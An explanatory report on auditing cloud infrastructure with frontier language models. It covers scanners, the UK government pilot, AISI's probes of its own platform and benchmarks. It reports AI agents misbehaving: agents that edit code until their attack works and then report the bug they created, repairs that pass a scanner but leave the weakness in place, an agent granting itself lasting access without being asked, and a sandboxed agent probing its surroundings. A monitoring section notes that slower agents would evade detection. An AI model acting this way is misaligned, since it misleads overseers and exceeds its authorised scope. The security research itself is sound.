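# Auditing cloud infrastructure with frontier language models: what the audits find and what they miss

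## Cloud infrastructure, its weak points and how it is audited

Cloud infrastructure is the processors, storage, networks and often the software running on them that a company rents over the internet instead of owning. Large providers such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud serve many customers from the same data centres. Each customer is called a tenant, and no tenant should be able to see or affect another. A cloud security audit is an authorised search of one tenant's systems for weaknesses that an intruder could use. Since early 2026, security teams have used frontier language models, equipped with ordinary security tools, to do parts of that search. Frontier language models are the most capable general-purpose AI models available at the time.

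### What the provider rents out, and who secures it

The basic unit is the virtual machine, a software imitation of a whole computer. One physical server can run dozens of them, each with its own operating system, and a layer of software underneath (the virtualization layer) stops them from reading each other's memory. A container packages a program with the files it needs but shares its host's operating system with other containers. This makes containers lighter than virtual machines but less isolated from one another. Providers also give each tenant private networks and check every request to read a file or start a machine against the tenant's list of permissions.

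The provider and the customer share responsibility for security, and the division depends on the kind of service. A customer who rents bare machines and storage is responsible for the operating system, the applications and the network rules, according to *Uphold the Cloud Shared Responsibility Model* (2024), a guidance sheet from the US National Security Agency. The provider secures the hardware and keeps customers isolated from one another. On a platform for running the customer's own code, the provider also takes over the operating system. With a finished application such as email, the customer is responsible for little beyond the accounts, the access rules and the data. AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model* makes Amazon responsible for the virtualization layer and everything below it. Even when Amazon runs an entire storage service, the customer decides who may open the files.

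The NSA warns that customers often assume the provider protects more than it does. Cloud platforms carry out a customer's instructions automatically, and nobody at the provider questions unusual ones, so a careless setting takes effect at once. The division of responsibility between provider and customer also limits what an audit can cover. Customers usually cannot test the provider's own layer and must rely on third-party assessments, so the auditor examines the customer's side.

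### Three kinds of weakness

A small online shop might have a rented web server, a database and a storage folder full of invoices. If an employee makes the folder public during a test and forgets to change it back, the shop has a misconfiguration, which is a setting that works as designed but gives someone access they should not have.

A known vulnerability is a publicly described software flaw, usually with a fix available. The shop has one if its web server still runs last year's version of a component whose maker has since released a fix. For example, React2Shell, a flaw in a popular toolkit for building websites, let outsiders run their own code on the server. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026) lists it among the unpatched flaws that intruders used to enter customers' systems in the second half of 2025.

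A zero-day is a software flaw that has no fix because the software's maker does not yet know about it. If the shop's payment software contains one, the shop is vulnerable to anyone who finds it before the maker does, even if every setting is correct and every program is up to date.

Most of a cloud audit deals with misconfigurations and known vulnerabilities, partly because the tenant can fix them by changing a setting or installing an update. Finding a zero-day means studying a program for errors that nobody has described, and the program's maker has to fix them.

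Intruders got in through misconfiguration in 29.4% of incidents in the first half of 2025 and 21% in the second, according to Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report*. Flaws in third-party software meanwhile overtook weak or missing credentials as the main entry point, with 44.5% of cases, a figure quoted in Security Boulevard's *Google Cloud Security Threat Horizons Report #13 (H1 2026) Is Out!* (2026). These figures cover one provider's customers, and the 44.5% does not separate known flaws left unpatched from zero-days.

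Later evidence points to the neglected updates. Greig (2026) reports in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month* that Google's threat researchers counted 141 vulnerabilities that attackers exploited between January and August 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. The researchers attribute the rise to attackers turning dangerous flaws into working attacks faster, rather than to a surge in zero-days. One group was exploiting a flaw in software from the security company BeyondTrust within four days of its disclosure, before a tenant that installs updates once a month would have fixed it.

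### Permissions and configuration files

Identity and access management (IAM) is the set of rules that determine which user or program may do what to which cloud resource. Each rule is simple, but together they are hard to follow because permissions pass from one holder to another. A user who joins a group gains the group's permissions, and a program can take on a role, which is a bundle of permissions meant for a particular job. Hu and Khurshid (2023), in *TAC*, treat these rules as a network and work out what each user or program can do by passing permissions along the links repeatedly until nothing changes. The configurations in their test collection, which they built to match the scale of real companies, average 137 entities, such as users and roles, and 1,282 permissions, more than most people could trace by eye.

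Some permissions let their holder gain others they were not given, which is called privilege escalation. The 2019 breach at the bank Capital One exposed more than 100 million customer records in this way. The intruder controlled a server whose role had too many permissions, and used it to take on a second role that had access to stored data. The permission system did not block this because its rules mistakenly allowed it.

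Instead of setting up servers, networks and permissions by hand, many companies now describe them in files from which the cloud environment is built automatically. This practice is called infrastructure as code, and Terraform is the most common language for it across providers. It lets an auditor see a mistake in the file before anything runs. But one bad file reproduces its mistake in every environment built from it. The files can also drift from the running system if an engineer changes a live setting and never updates the code.

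### Vulnerability records and severity scores

Each known vulnerability normally has a CVE entry, a public record with an identifier (CVE-2025-55182 for React2Shell), a short description and usually the affected versions. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reported that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 entries for 2026 by 13 November. Another tracker, CVE.ICU, had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of what the firm is seeing to people using AI to search for flaws. The share of flaws that attackers use has stayed at about 1.4%.

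The records are also becoming less detailed. NIST, the US standards agency that runs the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), used to aim to add severity scores and product lists to every entry. Submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025, and in April 2026 the agency began adding these details only to entries that meet its priority criteria (NIST, 2026). For the rest, auditors depend on whatever the submitter supplied.

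Severity is usually scored from 0 to 10 with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). In the current versions, 7.0 to 8.9 is high and 9.0 or above is critical. Most people see the base score, which combines how easily an attacker can reach and use the flaw with how much damage would follow. It describes a plausible worst case on an unprotected system, because the maker of a product cannot know where its customers have installed it. A separate set of threat metrics lowers the score if no working exploit is known. When nobody fills these in, the calculation assumes that attackers have a working exploit, although only three to five percent of CVE entries have known exploits, according to the *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* from the standard's working group, CVSS SIG.

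The environmental part adjusts the score for a particular installation. In the guide's example, a flaw that gives an attacker complete control of a network device scores 9.3. Behind a firewall the same flaw scores 8.7, which lowers it from critical to high, and adding an intrusion prevention system lowers the score to 7.7. Few organisations make these adjustments. The working group calls the value of extending the scores "often overlooked", and NVD supplies only base scores, according to its *Vulnerability Metrics* page. The organisation has to supply the rest itself, because someone must know where the device sits and check that the firewall really blocks the traffic. According to the same page, CVSS "is not a measure of risk". That warning matters in practice in a year of 100,000 entries, and Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, advises security teams to set priorities by evidence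 of exploitation, exposure and the affected system's importance to the business.

### Audits before language models

Rule-based scanners, programs that compare settings, code or versions with a fixed list of rules, have done most routine checking. The widely used scanner Checkov reads Terraform files and reports whether they pass each rule. Each violation is a finding, which means a reported weakness, whether or not it proves real. Scanners are cheap and fast, and they give the same result each time they check the same file, so a company can run one on every file change.

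Rule-based tools can find only the patterns on their lists. Hu and Khurshid sorted the ways of gaining permissions in AWS into five categories and compared four existing detection methods against them. None fully covered any category, and one well-known tool, Pacu, had only 21 patterns. The two researchers drew up the categories themselves and were presenting a rival detector. Their detector also relies on rules, in the form of 219 templates extracted by hand from a review of more than 14,000 AWS operations. Part of the gap therefore reflects how much work went into each list.

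A scanner's rules test for patterns, and an edit can remove the pattern without removing the danger. Adding more rules does not solve this problem. In *TerraProbe*, Alsaid, Nebolisa and Abbas (2026) asked three older language models to repair Terraform files that the scanner Checkov had flagged. In nine cases, the edit satisfied a rule about overly broad permissions and passed the scan, but left the broad permission in place.

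Human penetration testers instead try to break in, with the owner's consent and within agreed limits. The NSA recommends that customers have this done to their own tenants, subject to the provider's terms of service. A tester can ask staff what a server is for, or notice that a password left on one machine opens another. A good tester will back up a finding with a proof of concept, a harmless demonstration that the weakness can be used. But testers are skilled workers hired by the day, so they look closely at a few things and skip many others. Their results also go out of date quickly, since both the provider and the tenant keep changing the environment.

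### What an agent and a scaffold add

A language model by itself only turns text into more text. It can comment on a configuration file that someone pastes in, but it cannot inspect the server. An agent is a language model that runs tools, reads their output and chooses its next action in a loop. Given a scanner's report, an agent can open the file in question, look up the role it mentions, query the live system and drop the finding if the evidence contradicts it. It can follow up a lead as a tester would, but at any hour and across a thousand files, as a scanner can. It lacks the scanner's repeatability, and because it acts on real systems, someone has to decide what it may access or change.

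The scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory, instructions and a sequence of stages. Two teams using the same model can get quite different audits if only one team's scaffold makes the model check its findings.

An experiment on repair, a task related to auditing, shows how much the scaffold around a model matters. *IaC-Guard-V* (Chauhan, 2026) gave three models 70 misconfigured files to fix. With a single attempt, 32 to 50% of the repairs passed verification, depending on the model and the prompt. When the scaffold returned the scanner's output to the model and allowed up to two more tries, 68 to 92% passed. One model, asked to encrypt a disk, first changed an unrelated network setting, then made the right change after receiving the feedback. An open-weight model, one that anyone can download and run, did better with this feedback loop than the strongest commercial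 model did without it, at a twelfth of the cost per verified fix.

Those gains should be discounted, because the loop had three attempts where the baseline had one, and Checkov both supplied the feedback and graded the result. Alsaid and colleagues show why Checkov is a weak grader. The main model in their study cleared the flagged finding in 83.3% of its repairs. However, the planned environment could be compared before and after for only 14 of its repairs to real-world files, and human reviewers judged 71.4% of those to be deceptive fixes that left the original weakness in place.

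### The steps of an audit

A full audit has five steps. Many published ones cover only some of them, and in practice an agent goes back and forth.

1. Read the configuration. The auditor goes through the infrastructure code, the IAM rules and the network settings. In the online shop this is where the public invoice folder turns up, along with a web server whose role allows it to read all of the company's storage.
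2. Probe the running system. Files describe what someone intended, so the auditor also checks what is there: which machines answer from the internet, which permissions work in practice. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran an exercise of this kind.
3. Compare versions with public advisories. The auditor lists the installed software and looks for CVE entries and makers' notices that apply to it, as the research firm SemiAnalysis did in its audit of GPU clouds, which rent out the processors that AI models run on. The shop's outdated web component belongs here.
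4. Connect the weaknesses. An attack path is a series of weaknesses, each giving the access needed to use the next. The outdated component might look like a problem for the web server alone, and the generous role like untidiness. Together they put every stored file within an outsider's reach.
5. Triage. The auditor decides which findings are real, how serious each one is and which to fix first. The same outdated component on an isolated test machine with no data can wait, whatever its base score.

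## Reading configuration files and source code

An audit usually begins with a repository, the shared folder where a team keeps a program's source code, a record of every change to it and often the team's infrastructure code. An auditor can give a language model the repository, a rule-based scanner's report on it and any notes on what the system is for. Reading files requires no access to the running system, so a mistake by the model cannot interrupt a live service.

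The result is a list of findings, each giving at least the file and line, the type of weakness, a severity and a short explanation. Cloudflare's *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026) describes a stricter system that the company runs on its own code. An agent must state who the attacker would be and what boundary the weakness lets them cross. It must also supply a proposed fix and a proof of concept that works on the unaltered code. Cloudflare found that without such requirements, an agent may edit the source code until its attack works and then report the bug it created.

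### What a model can do that a fixed rule cannot

GLITCH, a scanner for infrastructure code, looks for hard-coded secrets, meaning passwords or keys written directly into a file. It flags settings whose name contains a word such as "user" or "password" and whose value is fixed text. *IntelliSA* (Mei and Fu, 2026) gives an example of a false alarm from this rule. A file takes a database user name from the company's configuration store and defaults to "ironic" if the store supplies none. GLITCH reports the default as a secret, but a language model can read the neighbouring lines and recognise that it is harmless.

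A model can also relate a setting to its purpose. *A Comparative Study of Rule-Based and LLM-Based IaC Security Misconfiguration Detection*, a master's thesis at the University of Turku (Bin Bari, 2026), describes files that hard-coded the environment's name as "test" and gave machines public internet addresses. Either setting can be correct in a test system, but the thesis classed them as development settings left in production. Two of the four models it tested caught this problem, while all three scanners missed it.

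The other advantage is that a model can follow a value from one file or service to the next. Suppose the online shop's website accepts a file name from a visitor and passes it to a second program, whose role can read all of the company's storage. The website's code, the second program and the role may sit in three repositories. A scanner that checks each file separately might report only that the role has too many permissions. Cloudflare has an agent for such cases, which starts a new investigation in another program's repository when it finds that an outsider's input can reach a flaw through that program. This depends on ordinary software as well as the model, because the agent needs an accurate map of which programs use which others.

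Unlike scanners, models can hold only a limited amount of text at once. Cloudflare's early version reached that limit after about an hour and lost track of bugs it had already found. The company now divides the work among many agents and keeps each below a quarter of its capacity. Repeated runs also help, since a single run of the early version found only about half of the bugs that several runs found together.

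### The UK government pilot

The clearest public account of such an audit across several organisations is *When AI Leaves the Lab*, a June 2026 case study from the Government Cyber Coordination Centre. The centre is a partnership between the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and its Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. For a month it ran weekly in-person hackathons in which teams from nine government organisations searched public repositories for weaknesses. The UK government publishes new source code by default, and this code had passed a review before publication, so departments could send it to model companies with little further checking. The centre gave the teams access to models and let them build their own scaffolds.

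The teams reported 407 findings, including critical weaknesses that could have let outsiders bypass a login, see data or run their own code on a server. One critical flaw, in the automation attached to a repository behind a key digital service, could have let an outsider run code and reach stored credentials. Departments already knew about some of the findings and had other protections in place, but some findings were new to them. They fixed all the critical weaknesses and found no evidence that anyone had exploited any of the 407.

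The models used £13,000 worth of tokens, the small units of text by which model companies charge, or about £32 per finding. The full cost was higher because this figure excludes staff time. On one team, a member checked every line of the results, confirmed which weaknesses were exposed and dealt with the false alarms. Specialists from the National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute also took part, and engineers had to make the repairs. An hour of checking per finding, at an assumed £50 an hour, would add £20,350.

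The number of findings is also an uncertain measure of value, because the case study does not report how many of the 407 proved real or how many were new. If half were both real and new, each useful finding would have cost about £64 in tokens.

The government has since reported larger numbers from a programme called Project Dromos, which found more than 1,300 flaws across 18 departments, according to Chapman (2026) in *AI uncovers 1,300 flaws in UK government cyber defences*. That is about 72 per department, compared with 45 per organisation in the pilot, but the increase may reflect differences in the amount or type of code rather than better testing. The pilot did not find every weakness in government code. Lojo (2026), in *Researcher Finds 100-Plus Flaws in UK Government Code*, reported in November that one researcher had found more than 100 serious flaws.

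### Three ways to organise the reading

One team in the pilot built a chain of six agents, named triage, validator, auditor, tracer, judge and summary. Each challenged the previous agent's work. In one case the chain lowered the severity of a finding after establishing that a backup mechanism was in place. The weakness of this design is that agents running on the same model may share its mistakes, which is why Cloudflare uses one model to find bugs and a different one to judge them.

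A second team started with rule-based scanners. Gitleaks looks for passwords and keys left in code, Trivy for known vulnerabilities and misconfigurations, Semgrep for risky code patterns, and Hadolint for mistakes in the files used to build containers. The team merged the scanners' output into a ranked list for the model. In the first of three stages, the model used the list as leads and read the source code itself. In the second, separate agents tried to connect findings into attack paths. The third stage checked whether each finding was valid.

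After auditing hundreds of services, another department wrote down its method as five Skills, which are sets of instructions that the Claude model loads for particular kinds of task. Any member of staff could then run the same audit on any repository.

*Can Developers rely on LLMs for Secure IaC Development?* (Firouzi, Bhatt and Ghafari, 2026) gives a reason to expect written instructions to help. Two people labelled the weaknesses in 430 infrastructure files from GitHub. When simply asked for a security analysis, GPT-4o found 42% of these weaknesses and Gemini 2.0 Flash found 51%. Both models found at least 67% when told to identify the configuration tool, list the weaknesses typical of it and check the code and comments for each one. These models are old, and newer ones may need less guidance.

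The case study gives no separate results for the three designs, so the pilot does not show which works best. The designs also overlap in practice. Cloudflare began with a 450-line set of audit instructions, then gave each phase to its own agent, and within about six weeks had a system that could cover 128 repositories. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre concluded that the structure around the model mattered more than the choice of model, in line with the AI Security Institute's research on scanning source code.

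The best pipeline for finding a vulnerability may depend on its type. *Hunting Vulnerabilities Using Frontier Models* (Guillardoy and Nickels) describes how Okta, which sells login software, ran four pipelines with two frontier models over hundreds of repositories. Pipelines with different sequences of steps tended to find different types of vulnerability, but using several also produced more duplicates and more work to sort them out. Okta got its best results when an expert who knew the code directed the agent to a risky area, such as a complicated login process.

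### Three studies that compare models with scanners

The pilot had no list of the weaknesses actually present, so nobody could tell what the models had missed. Controlled studies use files with known weaknesses and measure precision, the share of reported findings that are real, and recall, the share of real weaknesses that were reported. Both measures depend on who decided which weaknesses were real and how they decided.

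Mei and Fu had the most independent answer key, because seven people had labelled its 241 Puppet, Ansible and Chef files without using a scanner. After Mei and Fu removed one duplicate, the key contained 213 weaknesses. Their system, IntelliSA, runs GLITCH first. A small model then examines the reports in the four categories where GLITCH raises the most false alarms, and discards those it classifies as false. They trained this model on the verdicts of Claude Sonnet 4, which they estimate is more than 500 times larger. A company can run the small model on its own computers, without sending its files elsewhere.

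The totals below combine the published results for the three languages.

| Method | Real weaknesses found (of 213) | False reports | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLITCH alone | 180 | 150 | 55% | 85% |
| Grok 4 Fast alone, the best general model tested | 157 | 61 | 72% | 74% |
| IntelliSA | 162 | 22 | 88% | 76% |

The small model removed 128 false reports but also 18 real ones. That is a good result for most categories but a poor one for hard-coded secrets, of which the combined system found only about half. The totals leave out files in which the human raters found nothing wrong, although IntelliSA correctly passed about 95% of those. A "weakness" here is a pattern that suggests risk, without proof that an intruder could exploit it. Nearly a quarter of the 213 were comments about unfinished work or instructions that did not cover every case.

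Ghorab and Saied (2026), in *Towards Secure Cloud-Native Computing*, report a much wider gap between model and scanners. They trained the open-weight model Llama 3 to recognise misconfigurations in Kubernetes, the standard system for running containers across many machines, and ran it on 2,097 files from a public collection. The model produced 3,209 reports. Of the six scanners they compared it with, Kube Score produced the most reports, with 1,082, followed by Snyk with 1,058.

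Ghorab and Saied report no check of the 3,209, so this does not show that the model found three times as many real problems. Their training labels came from three of the scanners in the comparison, Kube Score, Snyk and Datree. If any one of them flagged something, the researchers counted it as misconfigured. The model scored above 99% for both precision and recall on one set of this data, but those scores measure agreement with the scanners, including any mistakes the scanners made.

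A fairer comparison is with the three scanners' combined output, which came to 1,686 distinct reports on the same 2,097 files after Ghorab and Saied removed the duplicates by hand. The model made at least 1,523 reports that none of the scanners had made, and these could be real problems the scanners missed or false alarms. Many Kubernetes rules concern reliability settings, such as memory limits and health checks, and have little to do with who can gain access. The model did worse on access control, where the researchers consider mistakes especially dangerous.

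Bin Bari's thesis compares four models with three scanners on 56 repositories containing 744 Terraform files and 86 labelled misconfigurations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 78 of the 86 from instructions alone, and 82 when the prompt also included similar examples with the right answers. The scanner tfsec found 79, Checkov 75 and Terrascan 45. With the examples, GPT-5.1 improved from 44 to 74, but OpenAI's smaller o4-mini dropped from 65 to 53.

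Sonnet found only three more misconfigurations than tfsec, too few to say that it is better. With examples, Sonnet's precision was also lower, at 41% compared with tfsec's 49%, which works out to about 120 false alarms for Sonnet and 81 for tfsec.

Both results depend on an answer key that may favour tfsec, as Bin Bari acknowledges, because its labels came from a tfsec scan that people then checked. A real weakness that tfsec overlooked was less likely to get a label, so some of the model's "false" reports may be correct. The breakdown by category is more useful than the totals. Sonnet found more hard-coded secrets, unrestricted outgoing connections and development settings in production, while tfsec found more public storage and overly broad permissions. A team would probably find more by running both than by running either alone.

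### Why a scanner and a model work well together

A model can use context that a scanner mostly ignores, but it overlooks things in a long file. A scanner applies its rules to every line, so it can pick out lines for the model to examine. The model then only has to judge whether each of those lines is a problem in context.

Mei and Fu tried Claude Sonnet 4 in both roles. When it searched the Puppet files by itself, it found 62% of the labelled weaknesses, and half of its reports were false. When it reviewed GLITCH's warnings across all three languages, it identified 85% of the false ones, and 92% of the warnings it rejected were false. GLITCH's rules can also help a model that searches on its own. GPT-5 found 43% of the 213 weaknesses when the prompt described each type in words, and 69% when it contained GLITCH's rules.

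The same division of labour works for ordinary program code. *QASecClaw* (2026) passed Semgrep's reports to a model for review and cut false positives from 560 to 64, while recall fell by 3.1%. That test used the OWASP benchmark, a set of sample programs with known answers, and real code is likely to be less clear-cut.

IntelliSA only filters what GLITCH reports, so it also missed the 33 of 213 weaknesses that GLITCH missed. The team in the government pilot avoided this limit by having its model read the source code as well as the scanners' list.

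Filters can also discard real bugs, and one way to prevent this is to take the final decision away from the model. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026), the model only reconstructs the surroundings of the suspicious code. A formal analysis program then checks whether the reported error can occur there. The method was tested on 200 warnings about Android device drivers, of which 40 were confirmed bugs. It removed 49 to 64% of the false alarms, depending on the model, and kept all 40 bugs. Every model tested lost some of those bugs when it made the decision itself.

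Scanner output can also mislead a model. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) gave models C and C++ functions along with notes from an analysis tool, and made some of the notes false. A false assurance that a safety check existed lowered detection of real vulnerabilities by up to 19 percentage points. False alarms did no significant harm, since the models looked for the supposedly missing check and often found it. True notes raised accuracy by only two points. A scanner's assurances are therefore worth verifying before they are shown to the model. Checking each claim in a separate step recovered 12 points of accuracy for one model, though the gain for a second was smaller and could have been due to chance.

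Cloudflare gave its bug-finding agents access to the scanner Semgrep, but in a month of runs they never used it. Instead, they read the code and ran pieces of it. Configuration files contain less that can be run, so scanners may remain more useful there. The advantage of combining scanners with models could still shrink, since the general models in Mei and Fu's comparison date from 2025 and newer ones may miss less.

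Neither tool can determine from a repository alone how a company has installed the code. Okta's models sometimes treated a program as open to the internet when it was not, so staff had to lower the severity of those findings.

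## Probing a running cloud environment

### What configuration files leave out

An auditor can send requests to the running system and read the replies to answer many questions that can't be answered from the repository alone. Clouds suit this work because a program can do almost anything there that a person can do through the provider's website, and can also query the provider to find out which machines exist and what permissions the program has. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, lists these among its reasons for expecting agents to cope well with cloud systems.

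Permissions are hard to work out from files because several sets of rules apply at once. In the online shop, the web server's role may allow it to read all of the company's storage. But the invoice folder can have its own rules, and the company can set limits that override the permissions in every account. An auditor who takes on the web server's role and tries to read a harmless test file gets the same result an intruder would.

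The shop's files may also miss network routes. They may describe the database as private even though another team has since connected the database's network to one that every contractor can reach. In a Unit 42 test on Google Cloud, agents discovered partway through that their network was connected to another and extended their search to it.

A live test also catches settings that someone changed by hand. If an engineer opens a database to the internet during an outage and forgets to close it, the infrastructure code still describes a closed database, but a single connection attempt reveals the mistake. Live tests can clear up false alarms like Okta's, which involved programs that were not open to the internet.

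In other respects, a live test is narrower than a review of the source code. It shows what one user or program can do at one moment, and a refused request may only mean that the agent worded it badly. The source code also covers paths that the agent never tried, so there is a good case for using both.

### The AI Security Institute's test of its own platform

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) used both. Over two weeks, its engineering, security and cyber teams had several frontier models look for misconfigurations in its research platform. It published the results on 7 July 2026 in *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*.

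The target was the platform's staging copy, where engineers try out changes before users see them. It runs on AWS, and AISI builds it from Python infrastructure code. The copy held no real data, and the exercise did not disrupt researchers' work. It had the same defences as the production version, the one in daily use, and AISI says the findings applied equally to both.

AISI assumed the attacker already had an ordinary researcher's access to a developer's virtual machine. From there, the agent tried to gain more permissions, reach other researchers' data or steal credentials. This starting point fits a dishonest employee, or an intruder who has stolen a researcher's login. The exercise therefore provides little evidence about how hard it would be to get in from outside.

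The teams used three methods. In the source review, they gave a commercial coding agent the platform's private repository and told it to act as a security reviewer. For the autonomous probe, they built an agent with Inspect, AISI's open-source software for testing models. It worked in the staging copy with a researcher's permissions, and its task was to reach information that a researcher should not be able to read. In the human-guided probe, a security researcher worked with a commercial coding agent and approved each action before it ran. The researcher followed the best leads by hand while the model continued its own search.

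The source review was the easiest to start but took the most staff time. It produced the most reports rated high or critical, but an experienced engineer who knew the code judged many of these less serious than the model had suggested, or impossible to exploit in practice. Some described compromises that AISI's engineers had made deliberately, and others did not account for protections elsewhere in the same code. A second model filtered some of the reports, but the most experienced engineers still had to judge which ones were important.

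Both probes found a misconfiguration in how the platform isolated its users. By combining five steps, an ordinary user could reach other people's work and data without those people doing anything. AISI's engineers could follow the path once they saw it, but they thought routine review would probably have missed it. One model found it for less than £150 in tokens, and the whole project cost less than £1,000. AISI has since fixed the misconfiguration.

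The probes probably needed less checking because their results came with evidence. If an agent reports that it has read another researcher's file, an engineer can compare the agent's log with the file. A source reviewer reports that something might be possible, so someone still has to find out whether it is.

The token costs leave out most of the expense. At £50 an hour, the rate assumed earlier for checking the government pilot's findings, one engineer working full time for two weeks would cost about £3,750. That is more than three times the project's entire token bill, and AISI drew on three teams. AISI did not publish how many findings it had or how many proved real, so the precision of each method is unknown. It also did not report how many attempts failed to find the five-step path, so other organisations cannot expect to match the £150 that one success cost.

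Every model in the exercise found something worth fixing, although different models suited different methods. A company therefore does not need to wait for the strongest model before starting. Larger token budgets might have turned up more problems. In separate tests, AISI found that raising the limit on computing power changed how difficult a task agents could solve.

### What the monitoring noticed

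An audit of this kind also tests the environment's monitoring, which a source review cannot do. AISI had two monitoring systems running in the staging copy. The simpler one, a basic commercial alerting product, flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity as a security event. The more advanced one combined scans of the cloud environment with a small sensor on each machine. It flagged some of the agent's more aggressive behaviour as abnormal, such as repeated attempts to take on credentials and unexpected network traffic.

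The difference probably arises because, as Unit 42 suggests, an agent with valid credentials operates as a legitimate user, so a system that looks for obvious break-ins has little to detect. The number and pattern of the agent's requests may still reveal it. An agent that worked more slowly or made fewer failed attempts would presumably be harder to notice.

AISI does not say whether the alerts concerned the five-step path, or whether they came early enough for someone to stop an attacker. The exercise still provides better evidence about detection than most tests of agents. AISI's simulated networks (cyber ranges) have often had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm, as AISI acknowledged in a comparison of open-weight and commercial models. A company that repeats the exercise can compare the agent's log with its own alerts to see which actions went unnoticed.

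### How much the scaffold changes the result

AISI's three methods differed in the agent, the material it worked on and the amount of human help, so the exercise cannot show how much each contributed. In early 2026 Wiz, a cloud security vendor, measured the effect of the agent separately with the AI Cyber Model Arena benchmark. The benchmark combined four ready-made coding agents (Wiz uses "agent" for the scaffold alone) with eight models, in 25 of the 32 possible pairings.

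Wiz based the 257 challenges in *Introducing AI Cyber Model Arena* on problems from its own research. They covered zero-days, known vulnerabilities, web applications, APIs (interfaces through which programs exchange data) and cloud security. The cloud challenges involved misconfigurations in AWS, Azure, Google Cloud and Kubernetes. All the agents had the same security software and no time limit. To score on a cloud challenge, an agent had to retrieve a hidden piece of text, so a program could mark the answer without human judgement.

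In Wiz's *The AI Offensive Security Benchmark*, the same model's score could change by more than 40 percentage points depending on which agent ran it. Agents also did better with models from their own maker. Google's Gemini CLI averaged 39.9% with Gemini models and 18.8% with others, and Anthropic's Claude Code averaged 37.5% with Claude models and 28.5% with others. No combination of agent and model came first in all five categories.

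The averages cover different sets of models, so some of the gap may reflect differences between the models. Wiz also counted the best of three attempts. If a pairing succeeded on 40% of single attempts, and the attempts were independent, it would score about 78% under that rule. A team that runs its audit once should expect a lower success rate. Known vulnerabilities in program code made up 176 of the 257 challenges, and the other four categories made up the remaining 81. Wiz has a commercial reason to stress how hard cloud work is for a general-purpose agent, though this matters less when it compares other companies' agents.

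Wiz concluded that models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 could not yet exploit cloud environments, but by July, AISI's autonomous agent had completed a five-step path in a working cloud environment.

Agents have since improved on simulated company networks too. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke into its hardest cyber range in every completed run, although AISI had not planted a route for them to find. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Thesis9 also notes that the model's cyber safeguards were off, no security team was watching, and a set-up error gave it a head start. These results suggest that the Arena's scores are out of date, but they don't provide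 new scores for cloud work because Zero Energy imitates a company's network rather than a cloud tenant.

A leaderboard on the website raesene is closer to cloud work and includes some newer models. It ranks models on a quiz and three tests called manifest, cluster and pentest. In Kubernetes, manifests are configuration files and a cluster is the group of machines that runs the containers. The table shows five of the models.

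| Model | Manifest | Cluster | Pentest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | joint 1st | 2nd | 1st |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | joint 12th | 1st | 2nd |
| GPT 5.5 | joint 1st | joint 5th | 16th |
| Kimi K2.6 | joint 7th | 9th | 3rd |
| Qwen3.6-35b-a3b, run locally | joint 12th | joint 5th | 6th |

GPT 5.5 tied for first on manifests and came sixteenth in penetration testing, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 did nearly the reverse. Ranks can exaggerate small differences in score, but changes this large suggest that a model may read configuration files well and work poorly with a live system, or vice versa. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre warns that a high benchmark score does not necessarily mean a model can find and fix real vulnerabilities. A team would do better to try several models on its own staging copy than to pick one from a ranking.

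The scaffold matters so much partly because many actions in a live test depend on earlier ones. Markovic (2026), in *AI agents in penetration tests keep stumbling at the same spot*, describes a review of 111 studies in which five researchers at California State University, San Bernardino, found that agents often lose track of credentials, network routes and what they are authorized to test when they move from one stage to the next. An agent may keep using an expired password, or take a plausible reply as proof that an action worked. In one benchmark cited in the review, only 31% of attempts at a whole test succeeded. A research system called Incalmo reached its targets in 37 of 40 simulated environments, compared with 3 for the strongest system it was tested against.

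Unit 42's scaffold, Zealot, handles this problem by keeping a single record of what the agents have found. A supervising agent reads the whole record and sends instructions to three specialists, one each for networks, web applications and cloud permissions. Unit 42 found this more reliable than passing information in a growing chain of messages. Zealot reached its target data in an isolated Google Cloud environment that Unit 42 had deliberately weakened. But people sometimes had to intervene, for instance when an agent spent a long time examining an irrelevant address.

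### Disruption, exposed data and agents that exceed their scope

An agent can cause trouble on a real system even when it follows its instructions. If it fails to log in too many times, the system may lock out the employee who owns the account. Cloud providers limit how many requests a customer can make in a given period, so an agent that sends thousands may leave too few for the company's own programs. An agent can also leave changes behind, as when one of Unit 42's agents gave itself lasting access to a machine without being asked. In a real audit, that access would be a new weakness until someone removed it.

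Probing a staging copy avoids most of the disruption. *Frontier AI* (2026), from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre, recommends that organisations ideally give the AI access only to a testing or development environment. But a copy built from the same files may lack settings that were changed by hand in production, and those settings are one of the main reasons to probe a running system. A company could let the agent work freely in the copy, then compare the copy's settings with those in production through an account that can only read settings.

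A live audit can leak sensitive data even if it breaks nothing. Whatever the agent reads becomes input for the model, including any passwords or customer records, and a hosted model runs on another company's computers. The government pilot sent out only public code, but a live audit of the online shop might send its customers' invoices to the model company.

Even a confined agent can learn a lot about its surroundings. AISI placed an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate a program from other systems. Despite some countermeasures, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and pieced together a timeline of some of AISI's research.

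A company that runs an open-weight model in-house to protect its data can still have a useful one. The locally run Qwen model in the table ranked sixth in penetration testing, ten places above GPT 5.5.

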